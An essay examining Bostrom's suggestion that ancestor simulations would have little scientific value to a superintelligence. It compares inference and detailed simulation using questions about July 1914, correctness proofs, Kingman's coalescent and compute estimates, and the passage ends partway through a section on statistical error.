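# Would a superintelligence need simulations to understand human history?

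## What is being asked, and about which parts of the past

An ancestor simulation is a computer re-run of human history, or of some variant of it, detailed enough to include the mental life of the people in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built a well-known argument on the possibility of such simulations in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He also considers why a very advanced civilisation might not bother to run them. One reason he suggests is that they might have negligible scientific value to it, which he calls "not too implausible given its unfathomable intellectual superiority". He introduces this suggestion with "maybe" and doesn't argue for it. It is still a substantial claim, because it implies that a good enough mind would have little left to learn about its ancestors by simulating them.

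The remark supports the second of three alternatives in Bostrom's paper, at least one of which he argues must be true: nearly all civilisations like ours die out before they can simulate their ancestors, nearly all those that can run such simulations choose to run few or none, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. If advanced civilisations have no reason to run ancestor simulations, we have one less reason to conclude that we live in one. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers calls this kind of obstacle a "sim blocker". A lack of scientific interest would not be enough, since people might run simulations for fun, but Bostrom separately guesses that advanced beings would have more efficient ways to get pleasure.

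We can assess whether the remark is right by considering how one finds out about the past, without taking a view on whether our own world is simulated.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to Bostrom's definition as quoted by Wikipedia. It must still obey the laws of physics and mathematics. For example, it cannot force a win at noughts and crosses against a careful child, because no winning strategy exists. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not find out, describes intelligence as the ability to exploit structure, as Newton did when he explained falling apples and planetary orbits with one law. Greater intelligence helps a system find more shortcuts of this kind, but only where they exist.

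A detailed simulation computes, step by step, what each part of a process does, where the parts are individual people or something smaller. A detailed simulation of the summer of 1914 would represent each minister, general and reservist, and compute what each did next from the situation a moment earlier. An ancestor simulation is especially demanding because it must reproduce brains in enough detail for them to have experiences, perhaps down to single synapses, though Bostrom thinks a planet-sized computer could easily run one.

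Bostrom's standard of success, however, is looser than a historian's. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) explains that a simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the people inside it. The simulators can fill in the rest when somebody looks, and edit a few brains if somebody notices a mistake. A simulated 1914 could meet that standard even if its ministers said quite different things from the real ones, but it would then be worthless as evidence of what the real ministers said.

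Inference means reaching a conclusion from evidence and general knowledge without stepping through the whole process in detail. A physicist can find the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. A historian who finds a telegram from Vienna in a Berlin file, stamped with its time of arrival, can conclude that Berlin had the message by then without reconstructing the telegraph office's working day. Some writers would question this contrast between inference and simulation. In *Dreams of AIXI*, Jacob Cannell uses AIXI as his model, a mathematical ideal of an agent that searches through all the programs able to reproduce its observations. He concludes that simulation is the core of intelligence and that human thought is a rough form of it, so more capable minds will run more detailed simulations.

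Retrodiction means working out a past state from present evidence, as prediction means working out a future one. It depends on traces, which are things that survive today and carry information about a past event because the event affected them. Traces include shell craters as well as diaries, since a trace need not have been made as a record. Retrodiction is a goal, and inference and detailed simulation are both possible ways to reach it.

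### Four questions about 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, and his wife in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia and declared war on it a month later, with German backing. Russia supported Serbia, France had an alliance with Russia, and by 4 August Germany was at war with Russia, France and Britain. Four questions about these events stand for four kinds of thing one might want to know about the past:

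- A lost particular: what did two officials say to each other in a conversation of July 1914 that nobody recorded?
- A cause: what brought about the First World War?
- A counterfactual: would a general war have come by 1920 had the Sarajevo assassination failed?
- A general pattern: how often do rival alliances slide into war?

The question of what was said in the conversation has one right answer, fixed on the day. How hard it is to recover depends on how much detail one wants. An order that one of the officials signed that evening might show that they had discussed Serbia, and might even reveal the gist, but the exact words would be much harder to recover. *The Structure of Opacity* illustrates the general point with a subway map, which is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens but useless for finding the hills. Whatever summary of July 1914 survives will likewise help with only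 some questions.

The question about causes is different, because even a complete record of what happened would not answer it. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, examine a kind of causal claim that is common in writing about the war, that X was a necessary condition of Y. This means that without X, Y would not have happened or, in a weaker version, would have been very unlikely. Levy argues, for instance, that Germany's support for Austria-Hungary depended on a belief that Britain would stay out. Testing this requires asking what German leaders would have done without that belief. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow (2009), in *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction*, points out that nobody can rerun history, so anyone who investigates causes has to rely on counterfactuals.

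The philosopher Preston Greene writes in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that simulations would help researchers tell causes from correlations if they followed the laws of nature and allowed the starting conditions to be varied. To study what caused the First World War, he writes, researchers would need to run a very large number of simulations and look for trends among them.

Even then, "what caused the war?" would need to be more precise. William Thompson, a contributor to Goertz and Levy's volume, worries that searching for necessary and sufficient conditions distracts from how much each factor mattered. Paul Schroeder, another contributor, asks instead what could have kept the peace, and thinks it almost impossible that leaders would have done everything peace required. Two historians with the same files, or the same simulations, could therefore give different answers without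 either being wrong about any event. A superintelligence would have to decide which question it was answering before it could answer well.

The counterfactual question changes one thing, the archduke's survival, and sets a time limit, so a war after that date does not count as a yes. Goertz and Levy's volume contains a disagreement on this point. Lebow argues that the balance of power was shifting against Germany and would have left it unable to fight on two fronts within three years. This suggests that if Europe had still been at peace in 1917, at least that danger would have passed. Levy accepts the trend but argues that German leaders could see it too and would have created another pretext while they still had the chance.

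Archives cannot settle this, because the events in dispute never happened. The most anyone can offer is a probability. Many scholars would rate war as highly probable. Lebow reports that when he suggested the war might have been avoided, colleagues often told him that something else would have started it. He suspects hindsight bias, the habit of judging an event more probable once it has happened. His suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that his colleagues are wrong.

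The general pattern leaves out names and dates. A single gunman has little effect on a frequency measured over many cases, much as a single molecule has little effect on the pressure of a gas. In 1916, during the First World War, the Quaker scientist Lewis Fry Richardson was already thinking about the mixture of order and chance in war. Nautilus' *Cloudy with a Chance of War* contrasts his ideas with the common view that the war was a catastrophic surprise, which nobody could have foreseen because nobody could have foreseen the assassin.

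Frequencies are also hard to establish, though, because somebody must decide what counts as a rival alliance and what counts as sliding, and there are only a limited number of historical cases. Lebow also doubts that such patterns are stable. In his view, social regularities last only within bounded settings that can break up abruptly, and he thinks social scientists' record on trends is arguably no better than their record on single events.

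### Three shortages

A question about the past can stay open because there is too little evidence, because there is too little computation, or because the model of how people and societies behave is wrong or missing. *The Structure of Opacity* gives a longer list of barriers. Some questions need a better idea, some take too much computation, some lack data and some depend on values. Others can be answered only by running the process through to the end, possibly because it is computationally irreducible, meaning that no method reaches the exact outcome with much less work. Here, computation covers both these questions and the ones that take too much computation. Values enter only where "what caused the war?" starts to mean "who was to blame?". A model of human behaviour counts as a better idea in the essay's list, but it is listed separately here because historians have no agreed laws of human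 conduct to start from.

A faster computer would affect the shortages differently, as an invented case shows. A cabinet of three ministers votes for war by two to one, and only the tally survives. The tally fits each minister equally well as the dissenter, so with no other evidence each has a one-third probability of having dissented, and a computer a billion times faster would calculate the same probability.

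Now suppose the council has sixty members, and enough letters and diaries survive that exactly one set of votes fits them all. No evidence is missing, but sixty yes-or-no votes can be cast in 2^60 ways, or about 1.15 × 10^18. A machine that checks a million combinations per second would need more than 36,000 years to check them all. A machine a billion times faster would need about nineteen minutes. A clever reasoner may not need the faster machine if it can find a way to rule out most of the combinations at once.

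In the example of the three ministers, we might also know that exactly one of them, A, resigned the next morning. If a dissenter was nine times as likely as either of his colleagues to be the one who resigned, the probability that A dissented is 9/(9 + 1 + 1), or about 82%. If custom instead obliged the losing side to stay on for the sake of unity, so that a dissenter was only half as likely as either colleague to be the one who resigned, the probability is 0.5/(0.5 + 1 + 1), or 20%. Both calculations are easy. The answers differ only because they assume different things about how ministers in that country behaved, and calculating faster would not correct a wrong assumption.

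Real questions tend to be hard to simulate for lack of both computing power and information. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of a Chinese government that wants to use simulation to plan an invasion of Taiwan. No computer could follow the actions of millions of soldiers and civilians. The planners would also need to know where Taiwan's troops are, what weapons its allies have kept secret and how good morale is, and an AI system cannot deduce such facts from first principles.

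The same essay gives an example of a poor model from Waymo, the self-driving car company. By 2021 Waymo's software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation, but when the essay appeared it still had trouble following directions from police officers, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. Making up for the poor model with more computation, by simulating an officer's brain instead of relying on general rules about officers, would require data about what is inside his head. The problem would then be a lack of evidence. That evidence is even harder to get for the ministers of 1914, since nobody can examine them now.

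Recovering the unrecorded conversation seems to depend mainly on evidence, and finding the general pattern mainly on having enough comparable cases and a model that fits them. Identifying the cause and answering the counterfactual require a good deal of evidence about Europe in 1914 and a sound model of its leaders, and may also require a great deal of computation. This sorting is provisional, because *The Structure of Opacity* warns that often the only way to learn that a problem has no shortcut is to look for one and fail.

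### Three positions

Bostrom's remark suggests that a superintelligence could learn whatever can be learned about the human past by reasoning from traces and general knowledge, so a detailed simulation would add almost nothing. Greene and Cannell come closest to the view that simulation is needed, because some questions, especially those about causes and counterfactuals, can be answered well only by stepping through history in detail many times from varied starting points. Understanding AI's essay supports a third view, that neither method can reveal much without new evidence, because both depend on facts about the world that somebody must first collect.

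## The case that inference would be enough

Bostrom did not argue for his suggestion that inference would be enough, but one can make a case for it in four steps:

- Someone who asks about the past wants to know a few properties of it, such as who gave an order or how likely a war was, and has no use for the full state of the world at the time.
- It is often possible to establish such properties without running the system that has them.
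- A more intelligent reasoner finds more ways to do this.
- A superintelligence would therefore seldom need to re-run history in detail.

Even if inference often works without simulation, the conclusion follows only if it would nearly always work for a clever enough reasoner, and if that is true of human societies as well as the more orderly systems that most of the examples come from.

### Why a few properties might do

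Simon (1996) writes in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that we are seldom interested in explaining phenomena "in all their particularity", and he thinks the natural sciences could not have developed otherwise. Chemists learned a great deal about how substances behave before they knew about molecules, and physicists learned a great deal about atoms before they had any theory of elementary particles. This was possible because behaviour at each level depends on only a rough, simplified description of the level below. An engineer, for example, can judge whether a bridge is safe without the right theory of the particles in its steel.

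Questions about 1914 are selective in the same way. Someone who asks whether a general war would have come by 1920 wants a probability and perhaps the main reasons for it, not the location of every reservist in Europe. Even the question about the unrecorded conversation concerns only two people in one room.

Extra detail can also fail to improve an answer. A commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, drew on experience with models of forest succession, which predict how the mix of trees in a forest changes over time. Leaving out some ecological mechanisms completely changes the predicted trend, but modellers can drop others with almost no effect on the margin of error. The commenter wrote that simulating a forest in enough detail to contain animals with awareness would use a phenomenal amount of computing power without making the forecasts more accurate.

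However, a short answer can still take a long calculation. "Would war have come by 1920?" is a yes-or-no question, but so is whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no general method answers that for every program. Wanting just a few properties helps only if they can be found with little computation.

### Programs that nobody has to run

In 2010, the LessWrong commenter rhollerith argued that an intelligent agent can usually learn what it needs to know without running a simulation. He was replying to Cannell's *Dreams of AIXI*, which predicts that more capable minds will run more detailed simulations. Rhollerith conceded that, in general, the only way to know everything a program will do is to run it or a copy of it. But he thought the chance that a sufficiently intelligent agent would ever need to know everything was negligible.

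rhollerith's main example was a chess program. Its owner probably cares only that it doesn't persist in making illegal moves and that it wins or draws as often as possible. Likewise, a bank wants its software to refuse unauthorised transactions, leave an audit trail, and never create or destroy money by accident. Both lists of requirements are short, and he argued that a skilled enough programmer can establish that a program meets all of them without running anything.

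He had in mind the correctness proof, a mathematical demonstration that a program does what its designer intended. Computer scientists began developing such proofs in the 1960s. Suppose, for example, that a bank's program can change balances only by subtracting a sum from one account and adding the same sum to another. Each transfer leaves the total unchanged, so the total after a billion transfers is the same as at the start. This argument covers every possible sequence of transfers, while a test run covers only the sequence tested.

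A quick calculation can also replace a slow one, as another commenter pointed out using prime numbers. Suppose a program checks whether a 40-digit number is prime by dividing it by every smaller number up to its square root. If the number is prime, a computer that does a billion divisions a second will need more than 1,000 years to finish. The Miller–Rabin test checks for a pattern in the remainders that every prime shows and other numbers usually don't. Twenty rounds take a few thousand multiplications, and a number that isn't prime has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing them all. Anyone who runs this test can predict the slow program's answer almost at once.

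Rhollerith expected causal models to be enough for predicting agents, meaning anything that chooses and acts. A causal model represents what influences an agent's choices and how. It might show that a minister backs the emperor unless the chief of the army objects. That could be enough to predict the minister's vote, though not the words of his speech. Rhollerith forecast that after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability, almost nobody would run a copy of an agent to see what it would do, because there would be more efficient ways to get whatever they needed. Cannell disagreed, arguing that engineers who need to know exactly how a complex system will behave have to simulate it.

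Rhollerith had some evidence for his view. Chip designers already used correctness proofs heavily, and he thought such proofs were rare elsewhere because human minds are poorly suited to writing them, a handicap a superintelligence would not share. But he also expected a superintelligence to have techniques that involve neither proofs nor simulation, and he declined to guess what they might be. That part of his forecast rests on a general confidence in intelligence.

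Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This gives some support to the view that inference would be enough, because a process that is opaque to us could be transparent to a better reasoner. Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" imagines how far such a reasoner might get with very little data. But we can't tell from our own difficulty with a process whether its outcome can be worked out without simulating it.

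In the same exchange, rhollerith posted a few lines of code for adding up a list of numbers, to show that a programmer can know what a program does without running it. He said he had never run the code, and offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that made it fail. A commenter called wnoise suggested a circular list, whose end leads back to its beginning, so the program would never stop adding. Rhollerith admitted the mistake but pointed out that wnoise had also found it by thinking.

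He was right about that, and tests on ordinary lists would not have exposed the problem. But he had been confident of a conclusion that depended on an assumption he hadn't noticed. A historian could make the same kind of mistake by reasoning flawlessly from the premise that a minister had read a telegram before he met the ambassador, when it was still unopened on his desk.

### From programs to societies

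Programs of the kind rhollerith described are unusual because, as he argued, somebody chose them. Rice's theorem rules out a general test for what programs do, but a programmer can still choose a program whose behaviour is easy to establish, and good designers avoid programs they can't understand. His examples therefore come from systems that people selected for being provable, unlike the Europe of 1914. A proof about a program also starts from its complete text, and no such text exists for a government.

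Even designed systems become harder to predict once people start using them. Simon describes the early development of time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. The designers knew how they had specified each system, but they had only fragments of theory to predict how it would behave when users made demands on it. Most designs had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". A superintelligence might have made better predictions from the same information. Still, a society has many more people in it than a time-sharing system, and it has no specification.

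Simon also gives a reason to expect some undesigned systems to be predictable. If a system is well adapted to a goal, an observer can often predict its behaviour from the goal and the surroundings, while assuming very little about how it works inside. A warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature steady in all sorts of weather, so a biologist can predict that temperature without a detailed weather record. Similarly, an army that wanted its reservists at the frontier quickly in 1914 would send them by rail, whoever its commander was. In such cases evolution, competition or deliberate planning has helped make the system predictable, as a programmer does by choosing an understandable program.

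Predicting behavior from goals works less well under strain. Simon writes that a bridge under normal traffic behaves simply as a level surface, and that we learn about its materials only when it is overloaded. Governments seem to have been under that kind of strain in July 1914. They had to choose quickly between aims that they could usually pursue together, such as supporting an ally and avoiding a general war. What a government did then could depend on which minister was in the room and what he believed about Britain, so knowing that it wanted both security and peace would not be enough to predict its choice.

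The analogy with programs therefore works better for settled institutions and broad patterns than for a crisis. This alone doesn't favour simulation, because a simulated minister would also need the right beliefs about Britain.

### An ancestry traced backwards

Population genetics has a shortcut even though nobody designed the system it studies. Suppose a geneticist takes ten copies of a gene from a living population and wants to know how long ago their most recent common ancestor lived. Humans and many other animals are diploid, meaning each individual carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, so a population of 10,000 such animals has 20,000 copies of the gene.

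One approach is to simulate the population forwards. In the standard simple model, each of the 20,000 copies in a new generation draws its parent at random from the 20,000 copies in the generation before. The run must cover about 36,000 generations, which is how far back the common ancestor of ten copies lived on average. This takes 20,000 × 36,000 draws, or about 7 × 10^8. Nearly all of these draws are for copies that are not ancestors of the ten in the sample, but the ancestors can't be identified until the run ends.

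In 1982 the mathematician John Kingman published a method that starts from the sample and works backwards. Any two copies have a 1 in 20,000 chance of sharing a parent copy in the previous generation, in which case their lines of descent merge. Ten copies form 45 pairs, so the chance that some pair merges in a given generation is about 45 in 20,000, and the average wait for the first merger is about 444 generations. The nine remaining lines form 36 pairs, so the next wait is longer on average. According to *the n coalescent*, an introduction to Kingman's model, a sample of n copies reaches its common ancestor after n − 1 mergers, so ten copies need nine. Each merger requires two random choices, one for the length of the wait and one for the pair that merges, so the method needs 18 random choices instead of about 720 million.

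The average age of the common ancestor is even easier to calculate. For a population of N diploid individuals, the average wait while k lines remain is 4N/(k(k − 1)) generations. Since 1/(k(k − 1)) equals 1/(k − 1) − 1/k, most of the terms cancel in the sum of the waits. Felsenstein's *Trees of genes within species* gives the total for n starting lines as 4N(1 − 1/n). With N = 10,000 and n = 10, this is 40,000 × 0.9, or 36,000 generations. The last two lines take 20,000 generations to merge on average, which is more than half the total.

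The method can also be used with DNA evidence. Nordborg (2000) explains that it is usually easier to model a family tree backwards in time, and that one can then add mutations to the finished tree if they are neutral, meaning that they don't affect survival or reproduction. In this example the branches of the tree add up to about 113,000 generations on average. If a stretch of DNA mutates once in every 10,000 generations along each line, the sample should contain about 11 mutations. The number varies a good deal by chance, but a geneticist who found twice as many as expected across many separate stretches of DNA would have reason to think that the population had been about twice as large. The geneticist would be inferring the population's past size from traces in DNA, without following any animal through its life.

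The shortcut assumes that variation is neutral and mating is random, so that every copy in one generation is equally likely to be the parent of any copy in the next. The simple version also assumes that the population stays the same size and that the stretch of DNA passes down whole, without mixing pieces from different ancestors. According to *Richard Hudson and Norman Kaplan on the coalescent process*, a commentary on two pioneers of the method, the predicted family tree depends only on the effective population size, whatever the details of the animals' life history. The effective population size is the size of an idealised population in which lines merge at the same rate as in the real one.

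The simple formula gives wrong answers when its assumptions fail. If one version of a gene helps its carriers survive, mutations influence who leaves descendants, so the geneticist can no longer draw the tree first and add the mutations later. If that version has spread quickly, its copies will usually share a much more recent ancestor than the formula predicts. If a mountain range divides the population, the lines of two copies from opposite sides cannot merge until one crosses it, so a single merging rate no longer fits every pair.

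Large samples also cause problems, because three lines may merge at once. Melfi and Viswanath (2017) prove that Kingman's approximation holds in the limit of large populations if the sample size stays of an order just below the cube root of the population size, N. Triple mergers become important when the sample size is about the square root of N. For N = 10,000, these thresholds are about 22 and 100, but they are only a rough guide for any particular population.

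Geneticists can often adapt the method, for instance by tracking which side of the mountains each line is on. This puts back some of the detail that Kingman's model left out, but usually far less than a full forward run would need. Past migration and changes in population size affect when lines merge, so departures from the simple model can help geneticists infer them.

The history of the method supports the claim that better reasoners would find more shortcuts. The geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher knew in the early 1930s how likely two copies of a gene were to share a parent, but it took about fifty years for Kingman to work out the full process for a sample of any size. Historians' failure to find a similar shortcut for a question about 1914 is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

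But the method relies on gene copies being interchangeable, which the ministers of 1914 were not. It also gives probabilities for many possible family trees without identifying which animal was the actual ancestor. Of the four questions about 1914, the one about how often rival alliances end up at war is closest to the kind this method handles, because its answer is only a frequency. A shortcut of this kind would not recover an unrecorded conversation.

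### What a faithful re-run could add

Another argument for inference is that simulating the past would be circular. A LessWrong commenter made this argument when discussing whether future civilisations would re-create their ancestors. A simulation shows what really happened only where it matches the real past. Small differences grow over time, so it will drift from the real past unless its builders keep correcting it, and they can correct it only with what they already know. Anyone who knows enough to build a faithful simulation therefore has little left to learn from it.

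The commenter said that nobody could work out what he would eat for breakfast tomorrow from other people's memories of him, however many they combined, because he almost always eats breakfast alone. He saw the same problem in Cannell's suggestion that simulations of the Roman Empire might reveal that a harvest in 32 BC was more important than historians had thought. If the builders didn't already know what the harvest had been like, he replied, the simulated one would almost certainly be different.

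The usual reply is that someone can know the rules of a system without knowing their consequences. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer. Simon writes that all correct reasoning only draws out what its premises already contain, but that "only God can make direct use of that fact". He gives the example of weather scientists, who know the basic equations of the atmosphere but need computers to work out what follows from them when vast numbers of variables interact.

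In *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, Beisbart (2012) defends a similar view in more detail. He argues that a computer simulation is a kind of argument that leads scientists from what they already know to a conclusion. The conclusion can still be new to them, because people don't automatically know everything that follows from what they know.

A hypothetical historian knows that a town's granary held between 80 and 120 tonnes of grain one winter, and she treats every amount in that range as equally likely. She also knows that the town rioted whenever the granary held less than 100 tonnes, and never otherwise. If she simulates the winter many times, about half the runs will contain a riot. She learns nothing new about the granary from this, because that fraction follows from her assumption about the grain.

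Now suppose she finds a chronicle that records a riot. She can discard every run without one. The granary held less than 100 tonnes in all the remaining runs, so she has learned something about it that no document mentions. The new evidence came from the chronicle, and the simulation only worked out what it implied. She could have done that in her head for this one town, but with a thousand towns that traded grain with one another, she might well have needed the simulation.

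A simulation cannot replace missing evidence, as the circularity argument holds, but we could still learn something from one. Another commenter in the discussion argued that because we know far more about the present and the recent past than about earlier times, we could test a simulated past by whether it leads to the world we know. The first commenter accepted that this might narrow the possibilities radically, but thought that far too many would remain.

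How much a simulation teaches also depends on who runs it. Simon mentions the Moniac, a machine built by the economist A. W. Phillips that simulated an economy with flowing liquid. He writes that it was useful for teaching, but that economists could easily have got the same results from simple equations. A superintelligence might similarly see many of our simulations as slow ways to reach conclusions it could reach directly. Beisbart's view implies that it could, in principle, reach any result of a simulation by working through an argument instead. But the argument might have as many steps as the simulation, in which case it would save no work.

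The reply to the circularity argument helps little with the unrecorded conversation. If a superintelligence knew the exact state of both officials' brains that morning, and everything they saw and heard, it might have to simulate them to find out what they said. But it would first need a way to learn their brain states and what they saw and heard. The reply matters more for the counterfactual question, because even someone with a complete archive of the real July 1914 would still have to work out the consequences of a failed assassination.

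## The case that detailed simulation would be needed

A chemist can test whether a catalyst matters by running a reaction with and without it. Historians can't repeat July 1914 with the archduke alive, but a good enough simulation would let them approximate that experiment. Greene writes that experiments and computer simulations do much the same job in the empirical sciences and differ mostly in the questions people use them to answer. He calls realistic simulations with adjustable starting conditions the "holy grail" for many forms of research, because researchers could use them to attach probabilities to claims about what would have happened. If a general war broke out by 1920 in 30% of the runs in which the assassination failed, researchers could put the probability of such a war without the assassination at 30%.

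### Changing one thing at a time

The historical record often makes it hard to separate causes from things that merely accompanied them. Suppose that the countries with the strictest railway timetables for mobilising their armies also had the firmest alliances, and that these countries went to war more often than others. Either feature might be responsible, and too few countries would have had only one of them to show which it was. A simulator could loosen the timetables, keep the alliances the same, and count how many wars followed.

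The same method could test Levy's claim that Germany's support for Austria-Hungary depended on a belief that Britain would stay out. Simulators would model July 1914 in 10,000 runs where German leaders held that belief and 10,000 where they expected Britain to fight. If war followed in 80% of the runs with the belief and 35% of the runs without it, the belief raised the probability of war by 45 percentage points in that model. It would still not be a necessary condition of the war, even in the weaker sense that war would have been very unlikely without it. This illustrates Thompson's worry about searching only for necessary conditions.

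A single run would show almost none of this, because nobody could tell whether its outcome, war or no war, was typical. Greene therefore asks for a very large number of runs, with varied conditions at the point where the simulated history departs from the real one. One or a few runs would be enough only for people who wanted to experience the war as entertainment.

Choosing what to change is hard. The German leaders' belief about Britain was based on things such as their ambassador's reports and their own reading of British politics. If simulators overwrote the belief, the ministers' opinions wouldn't fit their memories. Greene describes a similar problem, in which altering a simulation, for instance by adjusting people's psychology, can make it irrelevant to the question under study. The simulators could instead have the British foreign secretary bluntly warn Germany in early July, but the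 French and Russian governments might hear of it and become bolder.

The failed assassination is ambiguous in the same way. Austria-Hungary still has an attacker in custody and a grievance against Serbia if the gunman fires and misses, but it has neither if the archduke catches a cold and stays at home. Someone who answers the question by inference also faces the choice between these scenarios, though it is easier to leave the choice vague in an essay than in a program.

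All this suggests that simulations would be extremely useful, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would need them. Kingman's method let geneticists calculate the average age of a common ancestor without simulating populations forward in time. Greene gives no reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't find a similar way to calculate the probability of war.

### Running a program to find out what it does

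In the discussion under *Dreams of AIXI*, Cannell argued that no general method can predict an arbitrary program's output from its input more simply and quickly than running the program does. If the laws of physics are the program and Europe on 28 June 1914 is the input, then the quickest sure way to learn the outcome is to run the program. This holds for European history only if that history is computationally irreducible.

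Cannell thought that rhollerith's correctness proofs were meant for a different task. An aircraft designer wants to know how a plane will fly in a particular situation, such as cruising at 20,000 feet. A correctness proof has to cover every possible input, and Cannell thought this must take more computation than predicting the result of one. His objection has some merit, because questions about 1914 concern one Europe and some variants of it, not every possible Europe. But a proof can take far less computation than a run, as it does for the bank's transfers.

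His other argument starts from AIXI, the ideal agent that searches for programs able to reproduce its observations. AIXI gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then predicts the future by running these programs further. Some of them would compute whole universes with people in them. Cannell therefore thought it was a mistake to ask whether future minds would run simulations for entertainment or some other purpose, since any mind that approached this ideal would run them simply by thinking.

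He also applied the idea to history. He wrote that with infinite computing power, one could go through every history of the Earth consistent with present observations. The probability that Egypt had a good harvest in 32 BC would be the fraction of those histories in which it did.

This is an attractive definition of the best possible answer, and it would apply to an unrecorded conversation as well as to a harvest, but it is less convincing as a forecast of how a superintelligence would work. No computer could run AIXI itself, and a commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that the time-limited version amounts to testing all the programs one can and using the best. A chess player with unlimited time could follow every possible game to its end, but real players improve partly by learning which moves to ignore. Similarly, a mind with a large but finite computer might get closer to AIXI's answers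 by simulating less and choosing better what to simulate.

Tallinn (2012), a talk by a founder of Skype titled *Why Now?*, makes a more cautious version of the claim. It suggests that if the universe is computable, even a superintelligence "might have no choice but to run simulations" to make predictions and plans. The argument supports little more than "might" as long as nobody knows which processes can be predicted by a shortcut.

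### What researchers would want to know

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has questioned why anybody would create many simulated universes. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that they would do it for the same sorts of reasons people run simulations today, such as science, engineering and prediction. He adds that ethical concerns, expense or lack of interest could defeat these motives. Advanced beings might lose interest, for example, if simulations had negligible scientific value to them, a possibility Bostrom raises. Chalmers gives a good reason for curious beings to run simulations if they can still learn from them, but the dispute is over whether a superintelligence would still have anything to learn that way.

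Bostrom himself has imagined rerunning human history to see what could be learned. He described the experiment in 2011 in Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, a series in which scientists talk about research they would love to do but probably can't. The experimenters would remove everyone except some bands of hunter-gatherers, erase all traces of advanced civilisation, watch for several thousand years, record the results and start again. A civilisation with superintelligent machines might be able to do this faster and with fewer resources in simulation, varying the starting conditions slightly each time.

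Bostrom said that with enough repetitions, researchers could find out whether nearly every history produces the same basic technologies, how often an effective world government emerges, and how likely an advanced technology is to cause human extinction. He called the results "really nifty statistics". This seems to conflict with his 2003 remark, though he could consistently believe that we would learn a great deal from reruns even if a superintelligence would learn very little.

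All of these questions are about general patterns. Reruns of this kind could also show how often rival alliances slide into war, and they would provide more cases than real history, where the small number is a major difficulty. They could not show what two particular officials said in July 1914, because a history that started again from hunter-gatherers would almost certainly never contain those officials.

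Bostrom told Scientific American that simulators might have to simulate every neuron in every brain, but not every molecule, because they would be trying to reproduce the general patterns of human history and not one exact run of it. Chalmers argues that the detail can stop somewhere above fundamental physics because brains are noisy. Any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did, and the person might then have behaved somewhat differently, but still in a reasonable and human way. Simulators therefore need to match the timing of neurons only as precisely as the noise allows, perhaps with some simulated noise added.

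Simulated people who behave plausibly are good enough for statistics about wars, but not for recovering what the official said in the unrecorded conversation, because a plausible sentence is still wrong if he said something else. Even the statistics may not require simulating neurons. Bostrom said only that simulating them might be necessary, and nobody has shown that a model with simpler people would get the frequencies wrong.

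Simulators might hope to save computation by fully simulating only the people who mattered, such as the cabinets of the great powers. Bostrom considers simulations in which most people are "shadow-people", with just enough detail for the fully simulated people to notice nothing odd, but he says it isn't clear how much computation this would save. Chalmers points out that places are hard to leave out too. If a simulation contained only New York, a New Yorker who came home from San Francisco would need detailed memories of the trip, and producing them would require a detailed model of San Francisco. He thinks it might be easier to simulate a fairly isolated population from an earlier period.

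In 1914, Europe's governments were reacting to one another and to their own publics. A minister in Vienna read telegrams from Berlin and St Petersburg, and the people who wrote them were reacting to crowds, newspapers and telegrams they had received. A simulation of a few cabinets would need some way to produce all these messages, and if it produced them badly, the simulated ministers would respond to a different crisis from the one that happened.

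### The price of 10,000 runs

Bostrom estimates how many operations it would take to simulate the entire mental history of humankind by multiplying 100 billion people, 50 years of life each, 30 million seconds in a year, and between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second for each brain. The lower figure for a brain is extrapolated from the computation needed to reproduce what a piece of the retina does, and the upper one comes from the number of synapses and how often they fire. He puts the total at 10^33 to 10^36 operations. He also cites a rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations a second.

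On these figures, 10,000 complete runs of human history, each with a failed assassination in Sarajevo, would take at most 10^40 operations, which the planet-sized computer would finish in a hundredth of a second. Bostrom's four numbers multiply to between 1.5 × 10^34 and 1.5 × 10^37, somewhat more than he states, so the runs might take 0.15 seconds, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.

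A larger gap in the estimate is that it covers only brains. Simulating the rest of the world only when somebody looks at it would not be enough for a researcher, because unobserved weather can ruin a harvest and an unobserved virus can kill a minister.

In a year, the planet-sized computer could perform about 3 × 10^49 operations. Divided among 10,000 runs, that gives each run about three billion times as many operations as Bostrom's upper figure, which is enough for an environment that takes much more computation to simulate. It isn't enough to simulate every atom. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so the machine would take about three years to perform one operation for each of them, and a single run would need to update each atom an enormous number of times.

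The amount of computation required is therefore a weak objection to simulating history at the level of neurons, provided that somebody can build a computer far faster than today's. The biggest scientific supercomputers now perform a little over 10^18 operations a second, and at that speed 10^40 operations would take about 300 trillion years.

### What half a percentage point means

Suppose the simulators run the Sarajevo counterfactual 10,000 times and a general war follows in 3,000 of the runs, or 30%. If the runs are independent, the standard error of a proportion p found in n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000), or about 0.46 percentage points. If the simulators repeated the exercise with new random variations, they would get between about 29% and 31% roughly 95 times in 100. The standard error would be about 4.6 points with 100 runs and about 0.05 points with a million.

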